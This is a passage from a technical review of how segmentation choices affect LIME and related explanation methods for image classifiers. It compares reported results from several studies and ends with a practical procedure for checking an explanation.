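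Some of the segmentations used a text-recognition program to draw a box around each piece of text. Others divided the page into a plain grid, and others combined the text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. The last column of the table is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Segmentation | Rank agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
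| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes and one region for the rest | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and a 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

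Quickshift has the second-lowest deletion score in the table, normally a good sign, but its insertion score is about as low. The network's confidence collapses soon after the first regions are blacked out, and when regions are restored, it stays near zero until almost the whole page is back. The two scores differ by 0.007, about what a random ranking would produce.

The fifth row shows the segmentation mentioned at the start of the report, which had the best fit but poor test scores. Its ranking does worse than the average random ranking.

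Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations should use regions that match the structure of a document. This makes sense because an invoice consists of items such as a date, an address and a total, and SLIC cuts across them based on small differences in brightness.

But the size of the lead is hard to interpret. The third and fifth rows use the same text boxes, and the fifth adds only a single region for the rest of the page. That addition cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. Adding a region to the explainer doesn't change the network, so the difference must come from the masked pages and the order in which the test changes them. Telnoff and colleagues don't say how they treated the pixels outside the boxes when only the boxes counted as regions. If those pixels stayed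 visible, the test never hid the page's margins and lines, and the comparison with SLIC, which covers the whole page, was not quite fair.

The results also varied a lot between documents. The insertion score had a standard deviation of 0.303 for text boxes and 0.244 for SLIC.

### Finding the identification codes

A more concrete test is whether an explanation helps a user find a known flaw. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier studies cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks often rely on them. One estimated that this reliance affected 25% to 50% of predictions, and another found that accuracy fell substantially when the codes were covered.

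Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the identification code as the most important region. With SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one it ranked 71st, so a user who looked at the usual five highlighted regions would have missed it.

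They attribute this to the size of the regions. A code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper, which dilutes its contribution. This can't be the whole explanation, because hiding a region that contains the whole code still removes the code. The blank paper in the region may also have an effect, since black fill turns it into a dark patch. Splitting the code is probably at least as harmful. If it spans three superpixels and the network needs all of it, LIME gives each piece only a quarter of the full effect, as it did for the shape detector.

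The comparison is also one-sided, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents because the text boxes succeeded on them. They don't report how often SLIC ranked a code first when the text boxes did not. They also didn't cover the codes in these documents to check that the predictions changed. Still, other work provides good evidence that the network relies on such codes, and SLIC's average rank of 39 is so low that a fairer selection would be unlikely to reverse the result.

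### Fewer regions are easier to score

The plain 4 by 4 grid had the most stable explanations in the table, with a rank agreement of 0.975. The grid doesn't follow the layout of the page, so its stability can't come from meaningful regions. It has only 16 regions, and a small number of scores is easier to estimate than a large one.

This follows from the formula for LIME's sampling error. In the earlier example with 1,000 copies, each score had a typical error of about 0.006, regardless of the number of regions. Suppose the visible regions together add 0.8 to the network's output. With 16 regions, the average score is 0.05, about eight times the error. With 300 regions, it is 0.0027, less than half the error, so the order of the scores is largely random. Restoring the ratio from the 16-region case would require an error almost 19 times smaller, and therefore about 350 times as many copies.

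Telnoff and colleagues observed the same pattern. As they increased the number of copies from 100 to 8,000, rank agreement rose, but more slowly when there were many regions. On individual pages, agreement also fell as the number of regions increased. Their finest combination of boxes and grid was less stable than SLIC.

Rank agreement has another bias against fine segmentations. Spearman's correlation uses all the regions, including those that have no effect on the network. A blank margin cut into 50 pieces adds 50 scores close to zero, and their order changes at random between runs. This lowers the correlation even if the five most important regions are the same every time.

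Adding text boxes to the 4 by 4 grid made all four measures worse. Rank agreement fell from 0.975 to 0.843, R² from 0.508 to 0.328 and insertion from 0.589 to 0.522, while deletion rose from 0.126 to 0.133. The number of regions seems to be at least as important as matching the layout, because the boxes should have helped if matching the layout were the main reason for a good result.

When the grid around the text boxes became finer, from 10 by 10 to 30 by 10, R² rose from 0.244 to 0.285, but rank agreement fell from 0.763 to 0.615. The finer surrogate may describe the network slightly better, or its extra weights may just fit noise. Telnoff and colleagues don't say how many copies they used for these figures or whether they calculated R² on new ones. With 1,000 copies, the finer surrogate's 300 weights could produce an R² of 0.30 from noise alone, but with 8,000 copies they would produce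 only about 0.04.

Researchers should therefore compare segmentations that have a similar number of regions. Otherwise, they can get stable explanations by dividing the image into four quarters, but these explanations will show very little about what the network uses.

### Segmentation compared with the scoring method

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, came closer to a fair comparison by keeping the number of regions about the same. They divided images into either a 7 by 7 grid of squares or SLIC superpixels, with 49 requested. They combined these segmentations with different ways of choosing masks and calculating scores, which gave more than 300 complete procedures. They tested each one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using almost a billion queries in total.

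Four of the scoring methods work with any set of masks. Two are LIME's regression and the SHAP version of it, which uses the weights that lead to Shapley values. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations) scores a region by the network's average output over the copies in which the region is visible. PDA (prediction difference analysis) uses the output for the original image minus the average output over the copies in which the region is hidden.

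The researchers also tested a way to smooth the scores. Their masks have soft edges, so a hidden region fades gradually into its surroundings. They can give every pixel in a region the same score, as LIME does, or give each pixel an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covers that pixel. For example, if the masks for regions A and B cover a pixel with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, and the regions score 0.10 and 0.05, the pixel gets 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

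Pihlgren and Främling judged the results by the symmetric relevance gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score. They prefer it because either score alone can rank methods differently when the fill changes. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, with soft-edged masks in every row.

| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
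| Squares, smoothed scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

For LIME, replacing squares with superpixels raised the gain by 2.4 points. Smoothing raised it by 1.8 points for squares but only 0.8 for superpixels. Within a row, the gains from the best and worst scoring methods differed by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The claim in the title therefore holds for segmentation, but it holds for smoothing only with squares, because with superpixels smoothing mattered less than the choice of scoring method.

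The advantage of superpixels can't come from having fewer regions. Superpixels may be better than squares at grouping pixels that the network treats alike. Part of the advantage could also come from the masks, since ResNet-50 reacts more strongly to hidden squares than to hidden superpixels.

Smoothing uses no further queries. The improvement comes from assuming that a pixel near a border resembles both neighbouring regions, which seems roughly right. The assumption is plausible for convolutional networks because their receptive fields overlap and cross superpixel edges. All the masks had soft edges, though, so the experiment doesn't show how soft edges compare with LIME's usual hard ones.

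The choice of masks mattered more than segmentation or smoothing. With 400 copies, LIME gained 24.1 points when each region had an even chance of being hidden, but only 15.6 when the masks hid very few regions or almost all of them. KernelSHAP normally favours such extreme masks, but the SHAP scores were also better with random masks, at 22.3 against 17.3. The test may partly explain this result, because many of its pictures are about half covered, like LIME's random copies.

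The scoring method made a large difference when there were very few copies. With 50 randomly masked copies, RISE and PDA gained 16.0 points, while LIME and SHAP gained only 6.8. LIME's regression had to find 49 weights and an intercept from 50 outputs. A linear surrogate with as many unknowns as outputs can normally fit every output exactly, so R² would be 1 even though most of the weights were noise. With 400 copies, LIME overtook both simpler methods.

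### Grouping pixels to make explanations more stable

Gradient-based explanations favor detail over stability because they start with a score for every pixel. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* averages these scores within each superpixel. The method is not model-agnostic, but the effect of grouping is easier to isolate than in LIME, because there are no masks to choose and researchers can group the same gradients in different ways.

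The tests applied the method to 200 ImageNet photographs divided into superpixels, square patches or random groups of pixels, with the same number of groups in each case. The table shows the results for plain gradients, in percent.

| How the pixels are grouped | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 |
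| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 |

Superpixels again did better than squares with the same number of regions, and here the explanation involved no masking that could favour them. Compared with single pixels, superpixels improved insertion considerably but hardly changed deletion. The advantage was less clear for integrated gradients, where superpixels raised insertion from 60.5 to 64.4 but worsened deletion from 11.3 to 13.4.

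The researchers mainly wanted maps that stay stable between networks. They trained networks on disjoint parts of the same data, such as halves, made a map for each network, and found that superpixel maps resembled each other much more than single-pixel maps did. They also proved that averaging never increases the distance between a network's gradient map and that of an ideal network trained on unlimited data, as long as both maps are averaged over the same groups of pixels.

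The proof offers limited reassurance because averaging gradients within a group can make two maps agree by removing detail from both. Suppose the ideal network's gradients for two pixels are 4 and 0, and the trained network's are 3 and 1. If the two pixels form one group, both maps become 2 and 2, and neither shows that the first pixel matters more. The result holds for any grouping, even a random one. A single group covering the whole image would remove every difference between the maps except the difference in their overall averages.

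Grouping pixels into small quickshift superpixels made the maps much more stable with little loss of faithfulness, while very large superpixels reduced both. Between 1,000 and 2,000 superpixels worked well. LIME can't easily use this many, because its usual 1,000 altered copies of the image are too few to determine, for example, 1,500 separate weights. A gradient calculation gives a value for every pixel at once, so it doesn't have this limit.

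Stability between networks is also not always desirable. The researchers distinguish between people who want to understand a phenomenon, such as signs of a disease in a scan, and those who want to debug a particular network. If two networks use different parts of an image, someone debugging one of them needs an explanation that shows the difference.

### Networks that perform alike

How common such differences are matters when users treat an explanation of one network as evidence about the task. Re Depaolini and Hasson divided each AI-generated picture into at most 150 SLIC superpixels and made 1,200 masked copies of it, in which each superpixel had a 70% chance of staying visible. For each of the six pretrained networks, they trained ten versions of the small final part that converts the network's features into a rating. They then compared the maps within and between networks.

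Maps from different versions of one network agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88, partly because the ten versions shared all of their pretrained layers. The researchers averaged each network's ten maps before comparing different networks, which reduced the noise further. Random masks therefore can't explain most of the weak agreement between networks described earlier. Agreement between networks was strongest for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have almost the same architecture.

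There is some independent evidence that the networks relied on different things. People's ratings of how authentic a picture looked correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of its quality, so a network could predict authenticity by detecting quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the correlation between the networks' predictions and the authenticity ratings was 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. A VGG network and EfficientNetB3 could therefore be about equally accurate even if the VGG network relied on quality and EfficientNetB3 also used something specific to authenticity.

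Networks can also be equally accurate on average and still disagree about individual pictures, so they should not be expected to have the same explanation. The predictions of Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, two of the networks, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings. This mathematically allows the correlation between the two networks' predictions to be anywhere from about −0.22 to almost 1.

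The surrogate's fit didn't indicate which networks used information specific to authenticity. Average R² ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across networks and was highest for the two VGG networks, which mostly tracked quality. For single pictures, R² ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, so an average is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation fits.

Changing the regions affected the explanations here too. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined the 60 trained versions into one model that averaged their predictions, and explained it with LIME and a method that covers squares of three sizes around every pixel. LIME's surrogate fitted the combined model relatively well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. But its maps correlated only at about 0.5 to 0.6 with those from the squares, and the researchers concluded that LIME could not adequately replace the slower method, which took several hours per picture.

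## Other ways to choose the regions

If changing the segmentation changes the explanation, a better way to choose regions might improve it. The choice of regions seems to matter more than many other details of the method. Knab and colleagues combined five segmentations with LIME and three variants that change how the explainer samples copies or fits the surrogate. Hiding the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 33 to 74 of 100 images, depending on the segmentation. For any one segmentation, switching between LIME and its variants changed this count by at most two images.

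Researchers have used regions supplied by people, by networks that outline objects, by random grids and by the classifier itself. Each source may make explanations more plausible, better at marking the right pixels, or closer to the network's own computation.

### Regions drawn by people

Colour-based segmentation works badly when a skin lesion fades into healthy skin or when branches partly cover a car. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline the object by hand or upload an outline. K-means clustering then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into as many regions as the user wants, and LIME scores them as usual. No region crosses the outline, so the user can find out how much the classifier depends on the lesion rather than on a patch containing both lesion and healthy skin.

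In a study with 20 participants, people rated LIMEcraft higher than LIME on every question and particularly liked choosing their own superpixels. These ratings measure plausibility. The researchers also added strong noise to ten handwritten digits, and LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's. This was partly because LIMEcraft kept the same hand-drawn outline, while the noise disrupted LIME's automatic one.

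The main risk is that people outline only what they expect to matter. Hryniewska and colleagues give the example of a user who overlooks a lesion and so doesn't mark it. The clustering still assigns the lesion to some region, but that region may consist mostly of healthy skin.

In medicine, the regions can come from established knowledge. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) explained an Inception V3 network that detects tumours in microscope images of breast tissue. They made each cell nucleus a region, using existing annotations or outlines from another network. They cut the background into nine squares because a single background region could have received a high score just for its size.

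Nuclei of tumour cells had an average score of 0.022, compared with −0.018 for the background squares. With an untrained network, the scores were close to zero. This suggests that the trained network responds to the nuclei that pathologists look at. However, the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05, larger than the averages, so the score of a single nucleus is not very informative.

Using nuclei as the regions also made the explanations more stable, but not enough to make them reliable. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.18, compared with 0.015 for ordinary LIME. The highest-ranked regions were more consistent than the rest. Graziani and colleagues used only 200 altered copies per image. Three of the five experts they consulted found the new explanations easier to understand than those from LIME and Grad-CAM.

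The black fill may be a problem, because nuclei in stained tissue are usually dark and the patch keeps their shape. The choice of regions also limits what the explanation can show. If the network relied on how tightly the cells were packed, LIME would spread the credit over many nuclei and pieces of background. The text boxes for scanned documents have the same limitation, although they helped expose the identification codes.

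### Regions from a network that outlines objects

Drawing outlines takes time, so Knab and colleagues automated it with SAM, the object-outlining network that did well on AttributionLab's coloured patches. Their method, DSEG-LIME, works as follows:

1. Place a grid of 32 by 32 points on the image and have SAM outline whatever it finds at each point.
2. Discard outlines that contain fewer than 500 pixels.
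3. Arrange the remaining outlines in a tree. If most of one outline lies inside another, as a car door lies inside a car, the smaller one becomes a child of the larger.
4. Take the outlines at the top level of the tree, and add each leftover pixel to the nearest one.
5. Run LIME on these regions. If the user wants more detail, replace the most important regions with their children and run it again.

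The last step would let a user learn that the car matters and then find out which part of it matters. But the main experiments stopped at the top level, so their results provide little evidence about the value of the hierarchy.

Knab and colleagues tested the method mainly on EfficientNetB4, using 100 selected ImageNet photographs, 256 altered copies of each and mean-colour fill. The table shows some of the results with LIME's standard scoring. The last column gives their measure of compactness, which is lower for more concise explanations.

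| Regions | Label kept when only the highlighted regions are visible | Label changed when the highlighted regions are hidden | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 77 | 72 | 0.17 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.15 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 0.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 0.12 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.12 |

SAM has a large advantage in the second column of numbers but not in the first, where watershed did slightly better. This is probably because SAM often puts the whole object in one region. Hiding that region removes all the evidence at once, while hiding three watershed regions may leave half the dog visible. The SAM explanations were also less compact. The result shows that they covered more of what the network needed, but a program that outlined the main object without using the classifier might do just as well.

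Another test removed the regions one by one, starting with the most important, and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With standard LIME, SAM scored 1.12, worse than SLIC at 0.81 and watershed at 0.79. With the three LIME variants, it scored between 0.44 and 0.50, better than any other segmentation. The variants made little difference elsewhere, so such a large difference here is odd, and I wouldn't rely on this measure to conclude that SAM is better or worse than the other segmentations.

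Knab and colleagues also gave the highlighted regions to a second network, EfficientNetB3. This network gave the same label as the first for 64 images with SAM regions and for 49 to 54 with the other types of region. They count this in SAM's favour, but an explanation that works for two networks may mainly show where the object is, which does little to help debug either one.

Regions that match objects need not match the classifier's evidence. If SAM outlines the whole guitar in the guitar photograph, LIME will probably highlight it for both "acoustic guitar" and "electric guitar". The explanation is plausible and both scores may be correct, but it can't show why the network preferred one label to the other. The user needs the fretboard and the body as separate regions to see that.

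An outline of a whole person can be too coarse in the same way. If SAM outlined a groom, the region would contain the transition from suit to neck that the BagNet relied on, but the user couldn't tell that the rest of him hardly mattered. Small shortcuts can also be lost, because the second step would discard the outline of a watermark smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22) and merge the watermark with its surroundings.

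DSEG-LIME remains model-agnostic, but it adds a second neural network whose mistakes can affect the explanation. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage was less clear for networks with smaller inputs, such as ResNet, and that traditional segmentation may work better where recognising meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

### Random grids

RISE needs no segmentation algorithm because its masks don't depend on the picture's content. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes, it starts with a coarse grid and keeps each cell visible with a fixed probability. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount. A 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image would have cells 32 pixels wide, but their borders would fall in different places in each masked copy of the image.

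The score of pixel i is

a_i = E[f(x ⊙ M)·M_i] / E[M_i].

M is the mask, M_i is its value at pixel i, and x ⊙ M is the image with every pixel multiplied by its mask value, so hidden pixels become zero. Without the soft edges, pixel i's score is the classifier's average output over the copies in which that pixel is visible. In the earlier example, the average score for "electric guitar" was 0.30 with the fretboard visible and 0.24 over all copies, so the fretboard would get 0.30. A pixel with no effect would get about 0.24 rather than zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

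The random shifts give every pixel its own score, but neighbouring pixels still have similar scores because most masks hide them together. This is partly an advantage for the unit that measures the contrast between pixels a and b. If the masks nearly always show or hide both pixels together, the unit outputs 1 when they are visible and 0 when they are hidden, so both score about 1, whereas LIME with black fill gave all the credit to one side. But a unit that measured only the brightness of a would produce almost the same map, since b is nearly always hidden when a is.

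*RISE* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that it outperformed existing explainers on automatic tests of cause and effect but was only competitive on a test based on human annotations. This fits the method's design, because its blurry patches don't follow outlines. They look less convincing than superpixels, but no single badly placed boundary can spoil the explanation. Pihlgren and Främling's comparison suggests that RISE is also the better choice when the network can be queried only a few times.

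### Regions from the classifier's activations

None of these regions depends on the network that the user wants to explain. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* introduces a method that does use the network, called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS). It groups pixels to which the network responds in similar ways:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations at several depths.
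2. Enlarge the grid from each layer to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a list of numbers from each layer.
3. Scale each list to a length of 1, then divide it by one more than the number of channels in the layer.
4. Join each pixel's lists into one.
5. Use k-means to sort the pixels into K groups. Each connected patch of pixels from the same group becomes a superpixel.

Most of the examples use ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with K = 5 and three layers of 128, 256 and 512 channels, so each pixel has 896 numbers. The third step strongly favours the shallower layers, although it is meant to balance them. K-means compares squared distances, so the same difference in direction counts about 16 times as much, or (513/129)², in the layer with 128 channels as in the one with 512. If the published procedure matches the code, the regions depend mostly on the shallowest of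 the three layers.

The regions still look quite different from colour-based ones. In a photograph of a ship, SLIC cut the sea into a grid, while NAS did not split it artificially. In a photograph of a monkey, NAS put the white tail and the white fur on the back in the same group, although they were separate patches. Using only the first layer gave regions that closely followed edges, and adding deeper layers made them simpler and more abstract.

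The researchers read some of these regions as evidence of which parts of an image matter to the network. The network was trained on a dataset with no class for people, and in a photograph of a woman by a car, NAS put her in the same region as the wheels. The researchers concluded that she was not relevant to the network's decision. But when NAS used ten groups instead of five, she got her own region, so the activations did distinguish her from the car.

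NAS never uses the class scores or the final weights that produce them, so it would return the same regions for "electric guitar" and "Labrador". The network may use only some of the information in the activations for a particular label. NAS comes closer to faithfulness to the process than SLIC does, because its regions reflect something the network computes, but it doesn't show that the network uses those regions as units when it classifies the image.

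To test NAS, the researchers averaged the pixel scores from existing explanation methods over its regions. They first checked how well the results located birds, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the share of pictures in which the predicted box overlapped the correct one by at least 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0%. With SLIC it rose only to 11.0%. The researchers report that NAS improved this score for every method and network they tried, but in their own figures the share for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the layers, fell from 44.9% to 36.7% on VGG16.

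They also removed regions from least to most important, which should keep the network's score high for as long as possible. LRP scored 25.1 with single pixels, 69.3 with SLIC and 61.3 with NAS. Grouping pixels gave much higher scores, but regions from the network (NAS) were no better than regions based on colour (SLIC). A search program that looked for the highest-scoring order removed the bird first in one picture, treating it as the least important part. That order still scored high because the network recognised the bird from the hole it left.

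Clustering the activations of all the training images of birds together gave a more promising result. One group contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and in one picture also a watermark. No colour-based algorithm would put a watermark in the same group as a bird's head. The grouping gives the user a reason to test whether the watermark affects the prediction, but doesn't prove that it does.

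With NAS, the explainer is no longer model-agnostic. It doesn't work for a classifier that is available only through a website, and the user has to choose layers for each architecture. Two networks also get different regions, which makes their explanations harder to compare. K-means starts from random positions, so the regions also vary from run to run. Hierarchical clustering avoids this but is slower.

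### Gradients added up over superpixels

Other methods keep ready-made superpixels and use the network's internals only to score them. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2019) scores every pixel with one forward and backward pass through the network, then adds up the absolute values of the scores in each quickshift region. SWAG, a later method from the same group, uses a modified SLIC.

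They removed the highest-ranked superpixels until VGG16 misclassified the photograph. On average, this took 34.5% of the superpixels with random rankings, 6.9% with LIME using 1,000 copies, and 9.9% with LIME using 100 copies. Guided backpropagation, the scoring method that was most consistent across networks, took 11.4%, so its single pass did almost as well as 100 LIME queries. Its top region matched LIME's for 45% of images and was among LIME's top five for 79%.

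These results are less reassuring given the randomisation test, in which guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed everything the network had learned. The method may do well here largely because strong edges often lie on the main object, and removing the main object changes the label. Absolute values also discard the difference between evidence for and against a class, and their sum tends to grow with region size.

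Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, avoid some of these problems. Their method also makes the explanation less dependent on any one segmentation:

1. Run Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's algorithm six times, with scale settings from 50 to 1,200, and keep all the regions of at least 20 pixels, even though they overlap.
2. Widen each region by five pixels, so that it includes both sides of its edges.
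3. Calculate integrated gradients for every pixel twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and combine them.
4. Select the region with the highest average score per pixel. Then repeat this with the remaining regions, counting only pixels that no earlier region has covered, until the selection fills the image.

The white baseline allows dark pixels to score. In one example, a black beetle received no credit until the researchers added it.

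Using both baselines also helps with the contrast unit |a − b|, where a is white and b is black. Integrated gradients give a score of 1 to a and 0 to b with a black baseline, and 0 to a and 1 to b with a white one, so each pixel's total is 1. For a unit that measures only the brightness of a, the totals are 1 for a and 0 for b. The pixel scores therefore distinguish two units that had identical LIME explanations with black fill. Widening the regions then keeps both sides of the border in the same region, although averaging over a large region can make the two units harder to distinguish again.

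To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues started with a blurred photograph, restored the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the network's accuracy. On ResNet50, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.728 for XRAI, 0.727 for Grad-CAM and 0.579 for integrated gradients with both baselines. On Inception, the figures were 0.727, 0.724 and 0.634. Pooling over regions clearly improved integrated gradients, but XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM was negligible. When they measured the network's confidence instead of its accuracy, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI on ResNet50 (0.760 to 0.749).

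The test also suits connected regions. It plots results against the compressed file size of the partly restored image instead of the area restored, because the researchers thought using area would unfairly penalise coherent regions. XRAI had a much clearer lead when they compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines, but that comparison again measures plausibility.

### Sets of regions that keep the prediction

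A user may prefer to see a set of regions that is enough for the prediction rather than the five top-ranked regions. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) choose such sets in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate.

The method starts with a calibration set of images and an attribution score for every pixel. For each image, it finds the highest threshold at which the network still predicts the same label from only the pixels that score at or above that threshold. For 95% confidence, it uses a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of the calibration images. For a new photograph, the superpixel version keeps each SLIC region that contains enough pixels above the common threshold (100 by default in the published code) and replaces everything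 else with the average colour of the training images.

The table shows the results for photographs of ten kinds of animal. The attributions came from FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values quickly.

| Confidence requested | Average share of the image kept | Images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 24% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 18% | 88.2% |
| 85% | 14% | 84.4% |

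The user can therefore accept less certainty to get a smaller set, but the sets preserved the label slightly less often than requested. On 2,733 photographs of pets, the same method preserved the label only 90.5% of the time at 95% confidence, a gap too large to be due to chance. Scoring single pixels could preserve the label much less often. For one gradient-based explainer on photographs of dogs and cats, 78.7% of images kept their label with single pixels and 95.0% with superpixels.

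Part of the problem seems to be that the proof of the guarantee assumes any set containing a sufficient set is also sufficient. Suppose a network predicts "dog" when only the dog is visible, "sofa" when both the dog and the sofa are visible, and "dog" for the full photograph. The dog alone is sufficient, but lowering the common threshold may add the sofa and change the label to "sofa".

A guarantee can also be almost useless even when it holds. With KernelSHAP attributions, the superpixel sets at 95% confidence covered between 94.5% and 98.9% of the image on average, depending on the dataset. It is unsurprising that so much of the image preserves the prediction. Unlike an anchor, a conformal set carries no guarantee about the prediction when other content replaces the hidden regions.

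### Checking an explanation in practice

No source of regions is reliable enough to use alone, but LIME is cheap enough to run many times. For the guitar photograph, a reasonable check would be:

1. Run LIME with three segmentations that have similar numbers of regions, such as quickshift, SLIC and a plain grid.
2. Repeat each with three fills, such as mean colour, black and white, and with five random seeds. This makes 45 explanations.
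3. For each explanation, report R² on new altered copies that the surrogate was not fitted to.
4. For each pixel, count how many of the 45 explanations highlight it.
5. Edit the suspected feature in the photograph and see whether the classifier's scores change as expected.

At the 4.4 seconds per explanation that Lindl and colleagues measured for plain LIME, the 45 runs would take about 3.3 minutes. If each explanation highlights five of 60 equal regions at random, a pixel will appear in about four of the 45, so a fretboard that appears in 40 is a stable result. If it appears only with black fill, the score probably depends on the fill. If it appears only with quickshift, the result depends on where the boundaries are. If it appears with some seeds but not others, the user needs more copies.

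All 45 runs hide parts of the picture, and the network may react to the masks in the same way each time, so agreement between the runs isn't proof. Editing helps because it can change one property and leave the rest of the photograph intact. LIMEcraft lets users change an area's colour, size, position and rotation, or remove it and fill the gap with an inpainter.

Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. For one photograph, the network gave "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary mole, a probability of 54.8%. When they changed the lesion's colour, it predicted a benign keratosis with 99.8% probability. This may not be a fault, because colour is a legitimate clue to a diagnosis. When they removed hair from the picture, the probability of a mole fell to 33.5% and melanoma became the most likely class. They say the hair's effect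 was not drastic, but a change from a harmless mole to a dangerous cancer seems serious to me. The inpainter may also have altered the lesion where hairs crossed it, so the test needs repeating on other pictures.

For the guitar, the user could repaint the fretboard as plain wood and compare the scores for "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar" before and after. Repainting an equal area of the background would show how much the network reacts to editing in general. If only the fretboard edit lowers the "electric guitar" score, and the same happens in other photographs of acoustic guitars, the user has good evidence that the fretboard contributes to the mistake. If the score doesn't change, the network may still use the fretboard, since the guitar's body alone could be enough to keep the score high. The user can check this by editing the body alone and then both together.
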